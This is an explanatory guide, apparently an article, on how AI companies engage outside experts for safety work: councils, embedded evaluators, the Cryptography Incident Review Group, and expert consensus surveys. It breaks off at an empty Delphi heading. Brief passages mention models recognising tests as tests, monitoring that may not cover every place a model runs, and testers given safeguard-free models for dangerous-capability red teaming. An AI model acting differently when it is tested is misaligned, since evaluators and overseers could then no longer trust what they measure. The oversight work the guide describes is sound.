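# How AI companies work with outside experts on safety: advisory bodies, independent review and expert consensus

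## What formal outside advice is and why companies seek it

AI companies often ask people outside the company for advice on the risks of their systems, and over the past decade some have put these arrangements in writing. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has stopped sleeping and that her family would be better off without her. The company's safety team has to decide how the chatbot should answer, but nobody on the team has ever treated a patient.

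OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has faced this problem on a large scale. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* estimates that between 0.07% and 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that touch on mental health, which is 70,000 to 150,000 people for every hundred million. More than 170 mental health experts helped the company improve ChatGPT's answers, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

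### The parties

Those clinicians were outside experts, meaning people with relevant knowledge whom the company does not employ, whether or not it pays them. Some outside experts are researchers who study AI systems or their effects, usually at a university or research institute. Others are domain experts, who have practical experience in the field where people use the system. Each kind can answer questions that the other could only guess at. For example, a psychologist who has followed a large group of teenagers through their use of chatbots can tell a safety team which of them tend to come to harm, while a psychiatrist who has worked on a crisis line can tell it how the system should respond to a user in crisis.

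A company can consult outside experts individually, drawing them from a larger pool called an expert network. It can also appoint an advisory body, which is a named group that it consults under agreed terms. An advisory body that meets regularly and has no fixed end date is called a standing council.

A civil society organisation is a non-profit body, such as a child-safety or digital-rights group, that represents a public interest or the people a product affects. It may have plenty of expertise, but the particular reason to listen to it is whom it represents.

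An independent evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models, or reviews its safety claims, and reaches its own conclusions. One example is METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most advanced AI models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels most of the evaluations it lists "Partnership", including those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but it labels the entry for DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families, "No company involvement". Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but before a model is released, an evaluator depends on what the company lets it see.

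An embedded evaluator is an independent evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Companies use "embedded" more loosely. The non-profit research lab Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own embedded access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

### What makes an arrangement formal

A safety team can learn a lot from an informal call to a psychiatrist it knows. A formal arrangement adds named advisers, written terms, a schedule and a known recipient of the advice.

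Naming the advisers lets others check whether they know the subject and who else employs them. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an ethics board for years, but *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), a guide by the law firm CMS, noted that both companies declined to reveal who sat on it. Written terms settle what the advisers may see, whether the company pays them and what they may publish. A schedule makes it harder for the company to seek advice only after it has made up its mind. A known recipient can later explain what became of the advice.

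The agreement that Transluce announced in November 2026 illustrates such terms. Staff whom OpenAI has approved will spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay for the work. It decides whether to grant requests for further access, and it may ask for information to be removed from the report before publication. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

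Formal arrangements can still be confidential. The sample contract clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require outside testers to get written approval before they publish, and treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. An outsider trying to judge an arrangement may therefore learn that formal terms exist but be unable to see them. Evaluators have started to negotiate over what they can disclose. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces another project inside OpenAI, describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

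### Three purposes

Companies tend to give all their reasons for bringing in outsiders together. OpenAI wrote that outside assessments "help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, and increase transparency", and hoped that they would also foster trust. These reasons cover three purposes that place different demands on an arrangement with outsiders: getting knowledge the company lacks, having somebody check what the company claims, and gaining public trust.

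When a company wants knowledge from outside experts, it needs them to be competent and frank, but they don't need much independence and their advice doesn't need to be public. Before launching GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of subject-matter experts a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts worked through biological scenarios of their own from start to finish and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone of their own experience. The company wanted practitioners' judgement, which its fixed tests could not supply. OpenAI published summaries, but it would have learned just as much without publishing them.

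Checking a claim is more demanding, because the company already has a view on it and a stake in the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists both independence and expertise as requirements for evaluators, and rules out equity in the company they evaluate. There is less agreement about payment. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the company, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please it.

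A check also needs access to what is being checked. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) collects the objections to this. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And a model may recognise a test as a test. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the first two objections hold regardless, because examining a finished model cannot show what an earlier version did inside the company or who was monitoring it.

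OpenAI's work on distressed users shows how easily expert knowledge can be mistaken for an independent check. The company reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Clinicians gave OpenAI good help in deciding what that behaviour should be, and experts reviewed answers. But the answers were judged against OpenAI's own definitions, and OpenAI reported the results. The figure is evidence that the company used the clinicians' knowledge. An independent evaluator would still have to establish whether distressed people now get safe answers.

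Public trust depends on what outsiders can see. CMS candidly lists trust in AI products first among the benefits of an ethics board, but this motive also invites suspicion. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) use the term "ethics washing" for ethics principles that serve mainly as a public relations tool. The same criticism easily applies to a panel of distinguished experts.

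An arrangement can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the model's raw reasoning, which is good material for a check. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, but readers still cannot tell what, if anything, the approval changed. The same tension appeared that autumn in METR's closer work at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR could freely state its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative.

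Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly themselves if they come to rely on an ethics board's work, a drawback that companies mention less often. CMS had made much the same point five years earlier, noting that a board meant to share responsibility for ethics can instead relieve everyone else of it. The danger is greatest when the outside experts have time only for a quick review but staff assume it was thorough.

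### Four degrees of influence

The purpose of advice is separate from how much influence it has. Scales of influence go back to *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), an article about American federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The article ranked eight ways of involving residents by how much power residents had over the outcome. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, only looked like participation. Informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism, gave residents a voice but no assurance that anyone would heed it. Partnership, delegated power and citizen control were at the top.

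Four degrees are enough to describe outside advice to an AI company. The lowest is informing, where the company tells outsiders what it is doing and doesn't need a response. Arnstein thought informing could be the most important first step towards real participation, but she saw that officials often did it late in the planning, when people had little chance to change anything. For example, a company that briefs child-safety groups just before a launch is only informing them, even if it calls the briefing a consultation in the invitation.

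When a company consults, it asks for views and listens, but promises nothing further. OpenAI's well-being council, an advisory body that meets with the company regularly, roughly fits this description. OpenAI writes in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Consulting can be a charade. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven where officials asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health clinic, and called that participation in planning. Consulting can also change a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, so planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners were willing to hear that they had misunderstood the problem,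 though no formal rule required them to listen.

The third degree is advice with a duty to respond, in which a company commits in writing to answer each recommendation by a deadline and give its reasons. Arnstein's ladder has no exact equivalent. The closest rung is placation, in which residents can advise indefinitely but those in power keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Under a duty to respond, the company still makes that judgement but has to put it in writing, so the advisers can challenge it.

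OpenAI's handling of outside advice on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, came close to meeting a duty to respond. Someone might retrain the model for biological or cyber attacks, so the company tried the retraining itself to see how dangerous the result could get. Because few outsiders could have repeated such large experiments, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks and make structured recommendations. It changed the final retraining process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. But OpenAI was describing what it had done on one occasion, whereas a duty to respond binds a company before it knows what the advisers will recommend.

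The most powerful outside bodies make binding decisions. Schuett and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which does this for content on Facebook and Instagram. They point out that an ethics board that advises a company's directors usually cannot force them to do anything.

Arnstein called her ladder a simplification and said real programmes might need 150 rungs. It also has to be applied to experts with care, because she wrote about people with too little power over their own lives, for whom a higher rung was generally better. That does not carry over to a psychiatrist advising on a chatbot, who may know exactly how to speak to a suicidal person but not how often the company's software mistakes a song lyric for a sign of suicide risk. Someone has to weigh both, and for most product decisions the company is better placed to do so, provided it has to explain its decisions. Her argument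 applies more strongly where a civil society organisation speaks for the people who will bear the harm.

### From ethics panels to embedded evaluators

The first of these bodies dealt with ethics in general. In 2018 CMS cited the Ethics Advisory Panel of Lucid AI, a Texas company with about ten employees, Microsoft's AETHER committee, DeepMind's undisclosed board, and a public panel at DeepMind's health business that had first met in June 2016. AETHER was not a source of outside advice, since it consisted of Microsoft's own senior people. Google announced an external council in 2019 and closed it a week later. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a board on policing technology that effectively ended in 2022, when most of its members resigned.

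Later arrangements have given outside experts narrower questions and more material to examine. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI began to support outside organisations in testing early versions of its models before release. It set up its well-being council in October 2025. In September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Anthropic announced in October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Within two days safety researchers were complaining that the access fell far short of the "employee level" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised, according to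 NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Most recently, AI labs agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

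## Choosing the question and the form of engagement

A company that hires an auditor, or seeks any other outside advice, has to choose what question it wants answered. The best place to start is a decision the company has not yet made.

### Starting from a decision

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember what teenagers told it in earlier conversations. The safety team should begin by writing down what decision is pending, who will make it and when. The choice might be whether to turn memory on for users aged 13 to 17, leave it off unless they ask for it, or not offer it to them. Suppose the head of product will decide at the end of week ten, and engineers need two weeks to change the feature. Advice that arrives in week nine would be too late to change the feature without delaying the launch, so the experts need to report by the end of week eight. The team should name the decision-maker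 because the team itself may agree with the experts' report but lack the power to act on it.

The next step is to identify what the team doesn't know. The team can measure for itself how often the chatbot recalls something incorrectly. It probably can't judge whether a fifteen-year-old who mentioned self-harm in March is better or worse off when the chatbot brings it up in May, but a clinician can help with that. Teenagers are the people to ask about whether they would feel watched.

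Then the team should say what answer would change the decision. For example, it might commit to blocking any recall of self-harm if clinicians think the reminder would make matters worse in more than 5 of 100 test conversations. People can argue about the threshold, but setting it in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. If nobody can think of an answer that would change the plan, the company is only informing outsiders and should tell them so.

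A psychiatrist who is asked only to "advise us on safety" doesn't know which product the company has in mind, which risks it has already examined or what it could still change. She will reasonably talk about what she knows best and recommend something general, such as more care with vulnerable users, and the company can agree with her without changing anything. She could do much more with a request like "Here are 200 conversations in which the chatbot recalls something a teenager said earlier. In which of them would you have kept quiet, and why?"

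Outsiders judging an arrangement can ask the company for the same details. The dates are often the most revealing, since they show whether the company asked the experts before or after deciding to launch.

### Six forms compared

Most outside advice takes one of six forms. A company can use a standing council, an expert network or embedded evaluators. It can also commission a review with a set question, a deadline and a written report, convene a panel to examine a single incident or discovery, or hold an open consultation to which anyone may respond.

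| Form | Access needed | Speed | Cost | Usual output | Suits | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing council | Regular briefings and early plans | Months to set up, then the next meeting | Continuing fees and staff time | Advice, sometimes minutes | Decisions that keep coming back | Hears of launches too late |
| Expert network | Examples and a clear task | Days to weeks | Hourly fees, low per question | Ratings, comments, model answers | Specialist judgement on particular cases | Nobody sees the whole product |
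| Commissioned review | Evidence the company has gathered | Several weeks | A fixed fee and staff support | A written report | Checking a defined claim | The scope leaves out the main risk |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, documents and staff | Weeks of work, after talks over access | High: computing, security, staff support | A report, often with redactions | Checking how the company really operates | Access narrower than the name suggests |
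| Panel for one incident | The full findings, in confidence | Days to a few weeks | Low fees, but heavy demands on busy people | A short public statement | An urgent discovery or accident | Leaks, and no follow-up |
| Open consultation | Published plans only | Weeks to months | Cheap to open, laborious to read | A summary of views | Values and experiences the company may not know about | Starts after the plans are fixed |

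The choice depends mostly on where the missing knowledge is. If a specialist could answer the question from experience after looking at some examples, an expert network is usually enough, as in OpenAI's work with clinicians. With a network, the company can match each question to the right person, but it also decides which questions to ask. For example, a company may have a hundred psychiatrists help improve a chatbot's answers without asking any of them whether it should launch the product.

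When the evidence is inside the company, outside experts need access to it, however experienced they are. A commissioned review works when staff can assemble the evidence for the reviewers, as OpenAI did when it asked assessors to examine its retraining experiments on gpt-oss. But staff may overlook some of the evidence, and an embedded evaluator is more likely to find what they missed, provided the terms of access allow it to look.

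Standing councils are useful where similar decisions recur. Members who have followed a product for a year don't need a long introduction, and they may notice when the company quietly drops a promise. But if a council meets every quarter and the company launches something every month, eight of the year's twelve launches come in months with no meeting.

An open consultation can turn up problems that nobody at the company knew to ask about. However, it is a poor way to measure opinion, because the only people who respond are those who heard about the plan and cared enough to write. A thousand angry replies would therefore not show how common the objection is among everyone the plan affects.

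None of these forms settles a question on which specialists disagree. A company that picks five experts from a divided field can get almost any answer it likes, perhaps without meaning to.

### A panel for one incident: the Cryptography Incident Review Group

In November 2026, Anthropic had mathematical results, found by an unreleased AI model, that were relevant to the encryption used across the internet. The company needed to know whether the results endangered any system in use and how to publish them without causing panic.

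The results concerned lattice cryptography, in which breaking a code means solving a hard problem about a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Governments and companies are adopting it because future quantum computers could break older systems such as RSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one lattice standard, ML-KEM, already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company.

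A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), assessed the results. The fullest account of its origins is second-hand and deserves some caution. It comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of what Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said. By this account, Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, founded the initiative to coordinate AI labs, academics and NIST, the US standards agency; about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT; and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) confirms that Anthropic shared a collection of results with "several of us" on 16 November. CIRG's website listed 21 members, mostly academics, all serving in a personal capacity.

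The panel published its assessment on 30 November, two weeks after the results arrived. The most prominent result was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices, which are built from repeated blocks. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, where *n* is the size of each block. Making the blocks larger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

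But the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. CIRG estimated that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even their smallest versions. Older attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from practical. The panel expected researchers to improve the new attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

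It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level each application can support, and combine schemes that are based on different mathematics. It also asked standards bodies to prioritise more diverse alternatives.

The panel was careful to separate its own conclusions from the company's, writing that "Anthropic said it found no improvement" in attacks by non-quantum computers on mainstream lattice systems. Martin reported this as the panel's own statement. The difference matters because two weeks may be long enough for a panel to assess a result, but establishing that a company has found nothing else is much harder.

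Publishing the assessment on the same day as Anthropic's four papers was a good way to handle disclosure, because journalists could read an outside judgement of the danger alongside the claim itself. The fortnight before went less well. According to Basis Desk, Drake says Anthropic first planned to publish on 25 November, moved the date to the 27th because of Thanksgiving, and then to the 30th. Meanwhile, people on social media were falsely claiming that somebody had broken RSA. Drake blames accidental leaks from a review circle that was too large and used Slack, an office chat service, rather than an encrypted messenger.

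Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out the irony that announcing a panel meant to give measured guidance fuelled the speculation. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted about the panel while its website still listed its only statement as forthcoming. He then had to clarify that it was not an Anthropic group, as Otto (2026) recounts in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The website did not explain how the panel chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority. A panel that existed before the discovery would have given people less to speculate about. Drake says the organisers hope to turn CIRG into an independent non-profit, which would help with this.

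It is hard to tell whether the panel affected the content or timing of Anthropic's publication. Drake recalls that, before publication, Anthropic cut its estimate of the number of operations the attack would need from about 2^10,000 to about 2^1,000, but the summary of his account does not attribute the change to the panel.

The panel's reassurance was also narrower than it may have sounded. CIRG had answered a question about one package of results, and its statement did not cover AI and encryption in general. Within days the US National Security Agency was advising an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) explains that unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, had prompted the warnings.

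### A commission with a broad question: OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit commission also had a deadline, but it advised on philanthropy rather than the safety of AI models. OpenAI (2025) named the commission's four advisers in April of that year, as it prepared to expand the charitable work of the nonprofit that controlled the company. They were Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union; Monica Lozano, a former newspaper publisher and foundation president; Robert Ross, former head of a large California health foundation; and Jack Oliver, a lawyer and businessman who had co-chaired the anti-poverty group ONE. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to California governors of both parties, convened the group.

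Their job was to gather views from communities and nonprofits on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term problems, and to submit findings to the board within 90 days. They were sensible people to ask, since most had spent decades working with community organisations. The board was a clear recipient, but OpenAI described the task as informing its "philanthropic efforts" across health, science, education and public services. The announcement did not mention a sum of money to divide or a choice between programmes.

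The commission reported in July 2025. That month OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organisations as an early response, and by the end of the year it had awarded about $40 million to some 200 groups. But the company had promised potentially "historic" resources for charitable work before the advisers started, and a grant programme for community groups was likely anyway. If the board had asked whether to give the first $50 million to groups as unrestricted grants or spend it on AI tools built for them, the two answers would have led to different uses of the money, and outsiders could have checked whether the board followed the advice.

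### What companies must do, and what they have promised

Companies can't always choose freely how they work with outside experts. For the most advanced models, laws and public pledges now cover some outside involvement, though some are much more binding than others.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) must publish a framework describing their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, and a company that used none could comply by reporting that.

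The European Union goes further, though indirectly. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and couldn't find a suitable evaluator.

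On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The later agreement to hire auditors by the end of 2026 at least gives outsiders a deadline they can check.

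Government testing in the United States also relies on voluntary agreements. CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, signed new ones in May 2026. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

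Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making much of this compulsory. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, outlines legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training that it judged too risky. None of these proposals is law. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, notes that critics increasingly question the company's motives.

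These measures mostly concern catastrophic risks from the largest models, so they would give little guidance to a team deciding whether a chatbot should remind a teenager of something painful.

### Dividing 200 hours

Take the memory feature again, with invented numbers throughout. The team has ten weeks and can pay for 200 hours of outside experts' time. It might divide them like this:

| Form | Hours | Weeks | Task |
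|---|---|---|---|
| Expert network | 90 | 1–4 | Six specialists in adolescent mental health read test conversations and write criteria for good answers |
| Open consultation | 24 | 1–4 | Two youth workers help to write questions for teenagers and parents, and read the replies |
| Commissioned review | 70 | 5–8 | Two new reviewers test the nearly finished feature and report |
| Panel for one incident | 16 | 9 onwards | Four experts stay on call for four hours each |
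| Standing council | 0 | – | – |
| Embedded evaluator | 0 | – | – |

Each of the six specialists has 15 hours and spends 10 of them reading conversations. At six minutes per conversation, each specialist can read 100, for a total of 600 readings. The team assigns every conversation to three specialists to see where they disagree, so the readings cover 200 different conversations.

A random sample of 200 conversations is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If the chatbot says something harmful in 1 conversation in 100, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it does so in 1 in 1,000, the chance falls to 18%. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 conversations, and reading them would take 300 hours even if only one person read each. So the specialists' most valuable product is the written criteria, which the company's staff and software can apply to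 many thousands of conversations.

The reviewers in weeks five to eight should be new to the project, because people who wrote the criteria have trouble noticing what they left out. The reviewers deliver their report with two weeks to spare, which is the time the engineers need.

The team spends none of its budget on a standing council because choosing the members well could take most of the ten weeks. If the company already had a council, the team should ask it in week one whether they have chosen the right question. An embedded evaluator would be a poor use of the budget, since the uncertainty is about teenagers, not the company's internal conduct. The 16 hours in reserve may matter most after the launch, when real teenagers start using the feature in ways the test conversations missed.

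The plan should also change if the early readings go badly. Suppose the three specialists disagree about a third of the conversations. They may have understood the task differently, which a short call could fix. If they all understood it and still disagree, paying for more readings won't help much, and the team needs to find out whether the whole field is divided.

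## Finding out what outside experts agree on

A safety team can quickly find out what five advisers think, but their answers may be a poor guide to what their field thinks. Suppose specialists are evenly split on whether a chatbot should ever remind a teenager of something painful. If the team picks five of them at random, there is a 37.5% chance that at least four will give the same answer, and the team will probably conclude that experts agree. If 30% of specialists hold a minority view, a random group of five will include none of them about one time in six. Companies also tend to ask people they already know, who often know one another, rather than pick advisers at random.

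### Whose agreement counts

Before measuring agreement, the team has to decide which experts it means. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median answer among the 1,321 who replied to that wording of the question was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with the audience at a Harvard event, whose median answer to a similar question was in the 40–60% range. The slightly different wording and the progress in AI between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also more likely to be worried about it.

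Specialists in AI differ among themselves too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings, where AGI means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
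|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The overall average depends heavily on the mix of respondents. Academics made up 66% of Field's respondents and safety researchers only 9%, or about ten people, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge. The overall average on whether catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.13, slightly toward agreement. If the three groups in the table had been weighted equally, it would have been 2.80, slightly toward disagreement. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so even the averages within each group are rough.

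Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field thinks better communication could close this gap in knowledge. That may be right, but people who find the worry implausible also have little reason to read about it.

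Clinicians and rights groups would bring other concerns. A digital-rights group, for instance, may object that a fifteen-year-old never really agreed to let a chatbot remember anything. If a team pools everyone's answers into one percentage, the largest group can outvote the others. It is better to define each population in writing, such as "clinicians who have treated at least 20 adolescents for self-harm in the past year", and report its answers separately.

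Asking AI models would be much quicker than surveying experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey. It warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A team that treated the models as a second opinion might therefore count the same experts' views twice.

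### Two international statements

The best-known summary of the evidence on AI risks is the International AI Safety Report. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people wrote the second edition, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

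The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, and the process they describe has no vote. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government, and it makes no specific policy recommendations. A safety team can therefore use it to find out what evidence exists and where the gaps are, but shouldn't cite it as proof that a hundred experts endorse a particular safeguard. For example, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but an update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), found "significant disagreement" about whether such measures are good enough.

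The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. One reason was to complement a new United Nations scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's preliminary report of July 2026.

The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. The first version came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reports that its writers started from the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and revised the text over several rounds of comments. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus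 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, after a second meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. Contributors came from American companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft and Chinese ones such as Alibaba and Huawei, so their agreement is more interesting than agreement among colleagues.

However, "consensus" has a looser meaning here than in a survey. The account of the process mentions several rounds of feedback but no vote or threshold, so readers can't tell whether 60 or 95 of the participants would have put a given item on the list. It is also easier to agree that a problem deserves research than to agree on what to do about it. On mental health, the 2026 document recommends real-world trials with a cautious, gradual rollout, as in medicine. This would help a team plan a study of its chatbot's memory, but not decide whether the chatbot should mention self-harm.

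### What surveys have found

A survey can measure how much experts agree. In an influential early one, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society to say what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of these, 51 replied, a response rate of 55.4%. The questionnaire had 50 statements and took a median of 11 minutes to complete.

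On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each practice, and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The least popular practice, having companies notify one another before releasing powerful models, still got slightly more support than opposition.

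Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised these figures. "Third-party model audits" could mean a week with a finished model or six weeks inside the company with access to its staff, and respondents with either in mind could give the same answer. The survey also didn't ask for reasons, and the researchers acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they knew when choosing whom to survey.

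Company employees were the most enthusiastic group, with a mean of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. But they were less supportive of some practices that would restrict their employers, such as pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, where they averaged 1.4 compared with 1.9 among everyone else. That difference was not statistically significant, with only 25 company employees in the comparison, but it is still a good reason to look at the groups separately before quoting an average. The results mainly show what specialists thought in May 2023, so a company that uses them to find gaps in its own practice should check whether opinion has changed since.

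In a much larger study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

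The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were. The figure was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would cut both to about 12%, but would not bring any of the 24 risks below 5%.

Figures such as the 20% risk of catastrophe are averages and don't show that experts agree. Saeri and colleagues say that their experts disagreed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. A minority with very high estimates can raise an average substantially. In the 2023 survey on extinction, the mean was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The Saeri panel may also have been more worried than the field as a whole, since some people nominated themselves and everyone rated only their own areas of expertise. Only nine of the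 experts worked at frontier AI companies.

The study did test for consensus on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Experts tended to agree on the extremes. When the median rating for one of the groups involved, such as users, was "extremely vulnerable", they reached consensus 81% of the time, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". This was even though the test is stricter at the top of the scale, where only ratings of 4 and 5 are within a point of the median. For most risks, experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies the most responsibility. They weren't asked which safeguards would work.

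### The Delphi method, step by step

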